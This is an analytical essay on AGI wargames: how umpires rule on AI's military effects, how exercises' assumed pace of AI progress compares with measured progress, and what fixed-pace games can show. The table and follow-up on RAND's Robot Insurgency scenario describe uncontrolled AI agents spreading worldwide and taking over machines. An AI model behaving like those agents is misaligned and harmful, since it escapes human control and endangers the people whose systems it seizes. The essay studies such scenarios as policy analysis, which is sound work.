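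Semi-rigid adjudication might keep most of the advantages of judgement. Epstein's Opus judge moved away from the rulebook's target in about five of every six semi-rigid rulings, yet few of its outcomes changed on a second run. Human umpires could work in the same way, starting from a written number and explaining any change. For an action that nobody foresaw, they could start from the most similar one in the rulebook. The organisers could then publish the rulebook's number, the umpire's number and the reason for any difference, so that a reader who disagreed with the assumed delay could tell whether it came from the rulebook or the umpire.

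## Who decides what advanced AI does to military power in a game?

After deciding how capable an AI is, an umpire must still decide what it does in a war. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes a 2001 Pentagon exercise called Unified Vision, in which the control team told Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, that American forces had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. The American commander had never known where the missiles were, but the control team assumed that future American sensors would find them.

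Such sensors might find the missiles, but somebody would have to build enough of them, put them close enough and get each location to a bomber in time. The control team settled all of this in one ruling, and Van Riper could only complain afterwards.

### From an ability to an effect

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon describes the steps between an AGI's idea for a weapon and its military use. If an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, people would still have to set up factories and production lines, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms in battle.

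To rule on how an AI ability affects military power, a control team has to make assumptions about each step in putting it to use. Engineers have to turn the ability into a working system, and industry has to produce enough of it. The armed forces have to connect it to their other equipment, train people to use it and develop a doctrine for fighting with it. The control team also has to make assumptions about how the enemy adapts in the meantime.

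| Link | Assumption for an AI-enabled cyberattack | Assumption for AI that finds hidden submarines | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working system | The AI can break into the enemy's real networks | The software can pick out a submarine in noisy data | Trials against one's own networks and submarines |
| Production | There are enough chips to run it and enough ways into the networks | There are enough sensors in the right seas | Budgets and factory output |
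| Integration | The networks fail when the bombers need them to | A sighting reaches a weapon before the submarine moves | Timings from military exercises |
| Training | Operators can tell whether the attack worked | Crews trust the software enough to fire | Experience with earlier systems |
| Doctrine | Somebody has the authority to launch it | Leaders would risk nuclear war on the software's advice | Existing rules and interviews with commanders |
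| Enemy adaptation | The enemy has not disconnected or repaired its networks | The enemy has not deployed decoys | Tests against a team trying to defeat the system |

Copying the software for a cyberattack costs almost nothing, but achieving a lasting military effect is harder. Fearon expects an attack to disable a country's nuclear command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with missiles or overthrow the government. If a control team rules that the AI has shut the systems down, it therefore also needs to say for how long. The defender could isolate the systems more rigorously from outside networks and send encrypted orders using random codes printed on paper.

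Production is a much bigger obstacle when forces are hidden. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one and a 90% chance of sinking it once found. If these chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only about 21% of the time. They might not be independent, since one breakthrough could reveal every submarine at once, or one good decoy could fool every sensor.

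Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate an attack's chance of success, because a navy can practise finding its own submarines but nobody can rehearse the whole attack. He also repeats a suggestion that, if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. An umpire is unlikely to think of this option unless the defending players do.

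### Four ways to represent the effect

Declaring the effect, as RAND's cyber scenarios do, gets players to a decision quickly. But players cannot tell which links between the AI's capabilities and that effect the writers thought about and which they forgot.

Some games use a score for military power instead. *Intelligence Rising* has one for hard power, and the American research organisation MITRE (2023) wrote wargame rules in which dice stand for many weapons at once, as "a gross assessment of combat power". Scores make it easy to compare AI with ships or missiles. However, if AI adds two points to China's score, the American players can't tell from the score how to adapt, such as whether to buy decoys, disconnect their networks or bomb a factory.

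An expert can consider the decoys, the factory, and a player's suggestion of a lake. But players often can't tell from an expert's ruling how fast the expert thinks armies change. A player who hears that "the submarines are gone" has no reason to ask whether the umpire allowed three months or ten years to build the sensors.

In a combat model, the assumptions are at least written down as numbers, so researchers can change them and rerun the battle. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop wargame to represent robotic vehicles and vehicles with AI-enabled awareness of their surroundings. This is a sensible way to study how such vehicles might fight, but they are already on the battlefield when play begins, so the model leaves out the time needed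 to build them and train their crews. Precise results can also lead readers to mistake a guessed hit rate for a measured one.

### The Army gives itself speed

The US military ran war games about future technology long before the first AGI exercise. In 1996, the Army began a series called Army After Next to explore what forces it might need around 2025.

Army planners gave their 2020 force roughly ten times the speed of existing forces. Its aircraft could carry light fighting vehicles more than 1,500 kilometres at up to 200 kilometres an hour. At the highest of three levels of battlefield knowledge, its commander could understand the enemy's intentions and plan against them. A contractor designed the enemy force. According to Killebrew (1998), in *Learning from Wargames*, the staffs of the other American services upgraded their own forces, although the designers tried to keep the upgrades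 to realistic development schedules.

The U.S. Army (1997) ran small games at Fort Leavenworth partly to provide a basis for settling combat in the larger Winter War Game. Their main finding was that speed contributed most to success, though such a fast force could be expected to do well. One of the small games used a more conventional division, so there was some evidence that speed would be worth having, but none that the Army could build the new force's aircraft. In the larger game, the new force then ended the war before the older American units could arrive.

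Even so, free play turned up problems. The enemy moved into cities, forests and mountains, and used deception and electronic warfare. It still lost, but it slowed the American force and did much more damage to it. In the Winter War Game, the former official playing the President was reluctant to go to war, and enemy moves then exposed how much American forces depended on space. Killebrew says this made some senior officers question whether future games should include a powerful President. Later games did at least include the space problem.

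Reviewers were cautious about the series. Killebrew wanted repeated games with different players before anyone drew firm lessons. Darilek, Pirnie and colleagues concluded in *Issues and Insights from the Army Technology Seminar Game* (2001) that organisers needed to define more clearly how technologies, systems and military capabilities were linked. One of the project's leaders later wrote in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that he still felt guilty about failing to turn Army After Next into a workable way of fighting.

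### A future that players cannot reject

In the Future Warfare 20XX series, which the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored from 1995 to 2000, the designers settled even more of the future before play began. They gave players complete forces, including regiments of nearly 800 soldiers in robotic suits, along with doctrine and suggested ways of fighting. Vickers and Martinage (2001) explain in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series* that the designers had roughly 2025 to 2030 in mind but left the year unspecified to avoid "needless debate" about when the weapons might become available.

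The designers gave players an unfamiliar army to force them to use their imagination. In other games, they thought, players who got a few new weapons usually just added them to traditional units.

Three assumptions stayed fixed throughout the nine major games: nuclear weapons would limit wars between great powers, attack would tend to beat defence, and stealth would remain possible. Sensors had improved enormously, but Vickers and Martinage say the designers assumed that methods of hiding had kept pace. If sensors could have found everything, armies could hardly have moved, and the fighting would probably have been mainly long-range missile duels. The designers thought their assumption likely, but it also left the players more to do. An AGI exercise could just as easily assume the opposite, and its players would then learn that forces cannot survive by hiding.

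Players could reject weapons and depart from the suggested ways of fighting, but they could not change the basic assumptions about the future. American teams often refused to deploy the heaviest ground units because enemy sensors would probably detect them and they were hard to supply. Players also thought of promising new weapons, and the designers added some of them to later games.

Vickers and Martinage, whose research centre helped run the series, acknowledge that the three assumptions might be wrong and suggest that later games could change them. The period they had in mind has now begun, and short-range artillery, which had largely disappeared from their imagined battlefield, is still in use in Ukraine. RAND has compared its own games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states with the war in Ukraine. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson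 and colleagues (2023) urged designers to explain why they made their assumptions, so that people learn appropriate lessons from a game.

### Millennium Challenge refloats a fleet

Van Riper played the enemy again in the 2002 exercise Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 personnel. It used a scenario set in 2007 to test a concept for quick, decisive wars. Joint Forces Command, which was developing the concept, also ran the exercise.

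In Millennium Challenge 2002, the enemy side had to justify every capability it wanted, while the American side got several weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to have until well after 2007, including an airborne laser. Van Riper (2002) also counted the American missile interceptors in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a memo declassified in 2024. The first 50 of a new type were due in 2008. Even if they had arrived a year early, the Americans would have had 67 fewer than they fired in the game. The designers had not accounted for the time needed to produce them. Van Riper concluded that nobody should draw any conclusions from the apparent success of American missile defence.

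When the American fleet entered the Gulf, Van Riper attacked first, with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats. He sank 19 ships in five or ten minutes, according to Zenko. The control team ruled that he had destroyed only four. Van Riper says the team based that number on the minimum fleet needed to continue. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had the lost ships put back into the exercise.

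Kernan defended himself in a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The simulation had placed the fleet close to shore because the real ships taking part had to stay in permitted training lanes. The ships' simulated defences had started attacking civilian traffic, so the organisers had switched some off. He also had real troops waiting, and transport aircraft for only 36 hours. These are fair reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have lost 19 ships, but they do not explain why the control team later stopped Van Riper's forces from shooting at American troop transports and told them to leave their air defences in the open.

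The Air Force was pleased with the outcome, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes a general who said that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. But Van Riper's memo reproduces instructions for those defences to turn on their radars and absorb the expected strikes.

Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* described the exercise as the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. Zenko found that the same report acknowledges that the organisers eventually scripted the ending, which guaranteed an American victory. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* attributes this to the lack of a firewall, since the people developing the concept oversaw the control team and both sides.

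AGI exercises have the same weakness when the people who wrote the forecast also run the game, but their organisers have less excuse for overruling players. Kernan pointed out that a pure simulation can stop, go back and try again. An AGI exercise can do this too, because it has no real paratroopers waiting for a plane. If the players find a cheap way to neutralise a superintelligent AI's new weapon, the organisers can let the result stand, then replay the turn with different assumptions.

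### Would advanced AI shorten the delays?

People who expect slow military adoption can point to the Army's plans. Killebrew reports that in the mid-1990s its planners thought no major changes were possible before about 2010, because the programmes for those years were already in place. When the Army brought the date for a new family of light combat vehicles forward from 2020 to 2008, Vickers and Martinage predicted that the Army would either miss the new date or settle for a poorer design. The Pentagon cancelled the vehicles in 2009.

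Fearon adds that a smarter AI might not help much, because new weapons require many people to change what they do, and those people have conflicting preferences and information they keep to themselves. An AGI could quickly design a drone swarm, but the air force and navy would still disagree about which of them should control it.

AI-risk researchers reply that this treats AI as just another weapon, when it could also do much of the work of adopting weapons. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, expects faster-than-human AI to speed up innovation. He also expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, which would presumably include designing factories, writing manuals and planning logistics. Participants in a 2025 roundtable in the US Capitol similarly warned that AI could accelerate military research faster than existing oversight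 could respond, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Competition could also end some of the disputes between services that Fearon describes, because a frightened government may overrule them. Armies at war do adopt weapons quickly, as Ukraine has with drones.

The dispute depends on how many of the steps in fielding a weapon AI can speed up. Suppose a drone swarm would normally take ten years: three for design, four for production, and three for training and doctrine. If AI makes only the design ten times faster, the swarm still takes 7.3 years. If AI makes every step ten times faster, it takes one year. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so even a one-year swarm project that began when the coder arrived would finish three months after superintelligence.

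Short delays are much more plausible for cyberattacks, which need no new factory, than for finding submarines, which probably requires a lot of equipment in the sea. A game that uses one delay for both is likely to be wrong about at least one.

Scenario writers can decide how quickly an AI advance becomes military power without noticing that they have done so. A briefing might say, "In March, an American AI designed a drone swarm that can defeat any air defence. It is now June, and the Pacific Fleet has 50,000 of the drones." The second sentence allows only three months for production, integration and training, so players who expect slow adoption can no longer argue for it. If that sentence were instead "It is now June, and the navy is asking Congress for money to build a factory", the AI would be just as capable, but China would have years to respond.

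China's players might still attack at once if they believed the swarm was nearly ready. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. Scenario writers therefore also have to decide what Chinese intelligence reports about the factory. Writers who do not want to settle the dispute over delay can end the briefing with the design and make the players argue about how soon anyone could use it.

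## How have the assumed speeds compared with real AI progress?

Some AGI exercises assumed specific dates or speeds, and enough time has passed to compare these with events, though most designers were not making predictions. A fair comparison needs a standard for what counts as a match, ideally set beforehand. Of the three exercises below, only the AI Futures Project's came with enough published numbers to set such a standard.

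| Exercise | Premise about pace | What would count as a match | Events up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising*, with rules from 2019 and 2020 | AI climbs a four-level technology tree faster than the designers expected | Advances arrive in roughly the tree's order and at its speed | A close fit up to 2024, in the designers' own view. The top level is still ahead |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency, first run in spring 2025 | By early 2026, uncontrolled AI agents spread worldwide within a week | Agents that nobody controls take over machines in several countries | No such attack |
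| The AI Futures Project's exercise, which follows a forecast from April 2025 | An American company has a superhuman coder by April 2027 | An AI does the best programmers' work faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | Not due for another four months |

Robot Insurgency was roughly right about when AI agents would be able to break into other people's computers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came within months of the date RAND chose. So far, though, such agents have not spread around the world or taken over factories as the scenario assumed.

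### Fast by design, accurate by luck

By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had concluded, "to our chagrin", that the deliberately fast pace of *Intelligence Rising* had been more accurate than their own median forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, both experts and professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress on every question about test scores or computing power that was due to resolve in 2024 or 2025.

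The designers judged the match themselves, without a published list of dated predictions, but it is easy to see what they mean. A team that held the General Language Model card and its Prompt Continuation product in 2020 had something recognisably like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. The designers had expected new AI products to become hugely popular, though they had not foreseen ChatGPT in particular.

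The game did not anticipate who would build the most innovative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that small start-ups led its development, not the big firms that players run. Start-ups appeared in the game only as an occasional shock. A government player who learned from the game to watch Alphabet would have been watching the wrong company in 2022. The designers also say the game missed the growing role of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the rise of companies that release their models openly, such as Mistral and Meta.

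The match also covers only the lower part of the technology tree. At two years a turn, 2020 to 2024 is two turns, and the treaties, thefts and safety rolls that decide most games happen in later turns.

### *AI 2027* falls behind, then pulls ahead

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number in the forecast with the real one and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July they added a note raising the estimate to about 75%.

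The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the story, AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best real score was 74.5%. The $500 billion valuation predicted in the story came four months late. But OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Across the AI Futures Project's 15 gradable predictions, real progress ran at a median of 84% of the forecast pace. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category instead, which gave 58 to 66%. Time horizons were even harder to grade because the graph published with the forecast contained an error, and a grader could reasonably use either the graph or the model behind it. Progress ran at 66% of the predicted speed when measured against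 the graph, but was on schedule when measured against a central run of the model.

The forecasters were revising their dates at the same time. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By April 2026 his median had moved to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

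That second change is a judgement that the forecasters themselves consider shaky. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they called it a huge weakness of the method that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI progress. In the *AI 2027* story it arrives in August 2027, so after 19 months of revisions the forecasters were roughly back where they had started. An organiser who had slowed the exercise in February to match the grading would by November have been using a pace that the forecasters had dropped.

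### The measurements behind the November revision

They changed their minds mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and going through internal data. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

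Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, possibly by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original speed of 1. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had given it a chance of under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

Progress was running at 75% of the forecast's predicted speed in July and was five months ahead of its schedule in November. Both can be right because the July figure covers things like test scores, revenue and computing power, while the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. The November figure is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times, which would put the speed-up from AI at about 1.2 times by the same calculation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.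 Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the conclusion depends on it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included, and most people who write exercises never see those.

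### Is a superhuman coder four months away?

The obvious measure to check first is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports at 50% and 80% success, using more than a hundred software tasks. At the pace of *AI 2027*, the 80% horizon would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. If that doubled in four months, it would be about 53 hours at the end of the year, nearly five months behind *AI 2027*. This comparison is rough because Naam converted the 26.7-hour figure from scores on a different index.

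Naam mainly objects that such figures describe tests instead of work. He compared them with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. He calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizon from tests is 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI's models achieve inside the company. For Google the ratio is 41.

The gap is real, but an 80% standard makes it look especially large. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The average also hides very uneven abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users. The average can therefore stay well below 80% even when agents are reliable at some tasks. The failures matter more than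 the average for the exercise's premise, though, because a superhuman coder would have to do nearly all of this work.

Other tests show a similar split. METR's latest results on public models are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

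METR's own game fits this evidence fairly well, because the gamemaster judged how good the AIs were at work that is hard to check.

People working with AI are getting faster, even where AI cannot yet replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had only one task, and it compared one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

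Given these measurements, a superhuman coder in April 2027 looks early but no longer far-fetched. The methods Lifland and colleagues tried put the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, between February 2027 and mid-2028. The February date is hard to reconcile with agents' performance in October, when they still failed three quarters of the tasks in an important category of coding.

Grades of the forecast so far cover only the years before April 2027, when the exercise begins, so the part that players act out remains untested. Nobody has measured speedups like those in the later steps, where AI makes research 25 times and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

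### Nothing here measures military effect

All of these measurements concern software or research. The time horizon covers computer tasks, METR's assessment covers test scores, and OpenAI's report covers the daily work of an AI company. At most, they are evidence about whether engineers can build a working system, which is the first link between an ability and its military use.

Cyberattacks are closer to what METR tests because they are also software work, but even for these, the figures don't account for the defender. An organiser can use the November figures to support a fast pace of AI progress, but not a ruling that the enemy has lost its fleet.

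### Why one good match proves little

Very few exercises have premises that anyone can check, and with a few dozen exercises in existence, some would match real progress by luck. If five designers each picked a slow, medium or fast pace at random, and one of the three turned out to be right, there would be an 87% chance that at least one designer had picked it.

Designers also chose their premises for reasons other than prediction. *Intelligence Rising*'s designers chose the more accurate speed even though it differed from what they believed, because they wanted to teach players something. Its accuracy is therefore little reason to trust the next speed they choose for teaching. RAND's inaccurate speed is equally weak evidence against RAND, because its writers started with a crisis and chose an AI that could cause it.

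The AI Futures Project aims for accuracy, so its record deserves more weight. But 2027 was only its forecasters' single most likely year for AGI. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2029, that will be consistent with their forecast, even though everyone who played the exercise will have practised for the wrong year.

An exercise can also get the speed of AI progress right but the competition between companies wrong. *Intelligence Rising* did well on how fast AI would improve and poorly on which companies would matter. *AI 2027* was about right on revenue, but it put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and by early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real lead was two months at most. A shorter lead changes the game considerably, because a company that is nine months ahead can devote three months to safety and still be ahead.

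### How an extreme premise becomes ordinary

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the best AI's time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

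If time horizons doubled every four months from Opus 4.6 onwards, the best public models reached 40 hours in September. A scenario writer who gave a hostile state an AI with that time horizon in January would have seemed alarmist.

Reusing a script later can also change the game, even if the wording stays the same. In METR's game, the players had 200-hour AIs, about 17 times ahead of everyone else's 12 hours. On the same four-month doubling, real AIs would reach about 68 hours by December 2026, which would cut the lead to about three times. If organisers reused the script then and gave everyone else up-to-date technology, the players' 200-hour AI would no longer be far beyond anything their rivals had.

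## What can an exercise with a fixed pace still reveal about pace?

Kwa, who ran METR's game, wrote that METR expected AIs with a 200-hour time horizon in 12 to 18 months. That forecast came from outside the game, and nothing that three people did in two imagined days could have supported or weakened it.

The same is true of any arrival date the writers set as a premise. Suppose a group plays a game in which AGI arrives in 2028. The players hear the same briefing and face the same choices whether AGI will really arrive in 2028 or in 2045, so any given result is just as likely in either case. By Bayes' rule, a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Someone who thought 2045 twice as likely as 2028 before the game should still think so after a hundred runs.

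Players can still offer evidence about pace. If the scenario says China will reach AGI within 12 months and an engineer objects that the data centres alone would take two years to build, that is a reason to doubt the date. But the engineer knew this before the game began, so the organisers could have learned it by asking beforehand.

A good game improves understanding, but gaming is "not a solution method", as Schwabe (1994) put it in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*. Players will come away with some belief about the subject whatever the designers intended. Rubel (2006) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that gaining knowledge is unavoidable in wargames, so the question is whether that knowledge is valid, and he warns that errors can creep in unnoticed. In an AGI exercise, one such error would be to remember the date in the briefing as a finding of the game.

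A game can support claims about what would happen if a certain kind of AI existed, such as which officials would disagree about an issue or which part of the work would delay the rest. Some of these claims are about pace.

### Four purposes and the questions that suit them

The game designer Elizabeth Bartels sorts policy games by purpose. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) lists the four categories as systems exploration (exploring how a system works), alternative conditions (comparing decisions under different conditions), innovation (looking for new options) and evaluation (assessing how well something performs). Each purpose suits a different question about pace.

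| Purpose | A question about pace that suits it | What a game can show, given its premise | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a system | If AI agents did the coding, what would hold up the rest of the research? | Where researchers expect to wait | When such agents will exist |
| Compare conditions | Would officials choose differently with two years left instead of nine months? | Whether the time available changes their decisions | Which amount of time is more likely |
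| Find options | What would officials do to speed up AI development, or to slow it down? | Which measures they think of, and who objects | How many months each measure would gain or cost |
| Evaluate performance | Could officials carry out an emergency plan before the AI improves again? | Which steps are slow or missing | Whether the real AI will improve that quickly |

An exercise that always uses the same pace cannot compare paces, so it can serve only the other three purposes. RAND's Day After exercises mostly explore the problem and look for options. Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best only after they have analysed many more runs of each scenario.

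The wording of the question also affects what an exercise can reveal. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, Bartels tells sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Any hypothesis about pace from a focused game would still need testing outside the game.

### Two days with a 200-hour AI

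METR wanted to know how its staff would work with much better AI, what would slow them down and how much faster they would be. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities from early 2026, and Kwa was the gamemaster. Each half-day turn took 15 minutes, with five for a team meeting and ten to simulate five hours of work. The players recorded what they and their AI agents did in each hour in a shared spreadsheet.

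Kwa specified AIs with a 200-hour horizon at 50% success on tasks that are easy to check, and a 40-hour horizon at 80% success. They ran twice as fast as the fast mode of Opus 4.6, and they wrote as well as an entry-level METR employee when they had the relevant background.

Most people estimated that they had done one to two weeks of work in the two days, or roughly three to five times as much as they could have done with the real AIs of February 2026.

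The players also stopped spending days on an idea before trying it, because agents could build a rough version in a couple of hours. They spent most of their time understanding results or, for tasks near the limit of the agents' abilities, checking the work. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score, so the players had to plan their projects to have such a task ready by evening. Staying organised became harder because agents could pursue a player's three best ideas at once. By the second day, one player was spending all his time working out what his colleagues' agents had built.

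Kwa expects that once coding is nearly instant, most of a project's time may go to experiments, collecting data from people and waiting for feedback. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, quickly found that starting new runs and getting comments from other people held him up.

Kwa then sketched how a future METR project might go. The project takes about 42 days, and the agents work for only eight hours of that time, not counting the time to run the tests. They need three hours for a set-up that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. METR waits ten days for access to an unreleased model, spends eight days on internal review and gives the AI company 14 days to review the findings. Making the agents ten times faster would shorten the project by about seven hours, while halving the company's review time would shorten it by a week.

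Nobody had told the players that review would become the slow part, but the game's premise helped produce that result. Everyone outside METR kept the technology of February 2026, so the company's reviewers had no better AI to help them. In reality the company would probably have 200-hour AIs before METR did, and its review might take less than 14 days. The game was also too short for anybody to wait two weeks, so the long delays come from Kwa's knowledge of real projects rather than from play. The wait for experiments depends less on the premise, because a training run takes time however good everyone else's AI is.

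People may also find ways around the waits. Cunningham suggested that agents could predict what colleagues would say about a draft, or how a survey would turn out, so a researcher could revise the work before asking anyone. Kwa expects researchers to start long experiments before they know whether they will need them. The time saved depends on how accurate these guesses are, which a two-hour game can't test.

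### How much faster, and who says so?

The estimate of three to five times is the part of METR's game that people are most likely to quote, and probably the weakest part. Kwa himself cautions that the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done and that the figure would vary a lot between teams.

The gamemaster's own rulings set some of the pace, because he decided how well the AIs did on work that is hard to check. As an invented example, suppose half of a team's work is easy to check and AI makes that half ten times as fast. If the gamemaster rules that AI doesn't help with the other half, the team works 1.8 times as fast overall. If he rules that AI makes the other half three times as fast, the team works 4.6 times as fast. The AIs would have the same 200-hour time horizon in both cases.

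People can also be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up. A page on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 real tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools dated from early 2025 and are long obsolete, so the slowdown itself no longer matters much, but the size of the mistake is still instructive. The tasks took about 1.6 times as long as the developers had expected, and if METR's players were wrong by the same factor, their uplift was between 1.9 and 3.2.

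Kwa also used the game to estimate how uplift grows with time horizon. The calculation assumes that the speed-up equals the ratio of the two horizons, here about 17, raised to some power *k*. A threefold speed-up means that 17^*k* = 3, so *k* = ln 3 / ln 17, or about 0.39. For a fivefold speed-up, *k* is about 0.57.

The difference between those exponents matters a great deal for a forecast. Doubling the time horizon makes people about 1.3 times as fast with the lower exponent and about 1.5 times as fast with the higher one. To work ten times as fast as in February 2026, METR's staff would need AIs with a horizon of about 4,500 hours with the lower exponent, which is more than two years of a person's working time. With the higher exponent, they would need about 700 hours, or some four months. If horizons doubled every four months, AIs would reach the longer horizon in almost three years and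 the shorter one in slightly less than two.

All of this assumes that the relationship is a power law. One game cannot show that it is, and the players' experience is a reason to doubt it. A power law puts no ceiling on how fast the players could become, but if a tenth of their working time in February 2026 went on waits that AI cannot shorten, they could never become more than ten times as fast, however long the time horizon grew.

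The formula does make testable predictions. In METR's later pilot, people using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, the formula fits that result only if Fable 5's horizon is between about 34 and 55 hours. A horizon outside that range would not disprove the formula, because the pilot's single task was much easier to check than most of METR's work.

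### Two Moonshots and the time that is left

Players in RAND's Two Moonshots had to judge how much time they had, though they had no uplift to estimate. In the scenario, which RAND ran six times, players first learn that China plans to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

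In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, even though they had all heard the same timetable. Their sense of how much time they had depended in turn on what each of them meant by AGI.

Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency report explains that some people define AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others emphasise an ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. Two officials could therefore both believe a company's claim to have built AGI and disagree about how quickly to respond. One uses the first definition and thinks the company now has something like an unlimited supply of good employees, which the economy will take years to absorb. She wants to send experts to test the system and to start drafting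 a law. The other uses the second definition, expects the system to be far beyond human within weeks, and wants the President to act tonight.

The briefing gave these two officials an arrival date for AGI, and they made their own assumptions about how fast AI would improve afterward. Their disagreement is not evidence of how fast it will improve, because at most one of them is right and the game can't show which.

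The exercise is still evidence of what officials believe. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the lead over China to reach an understanding with it. Such beliefs could even speed up real progress towards AGI, because a government that expects the race to be over in a year is more likely to pay for computing power and drop regulations.

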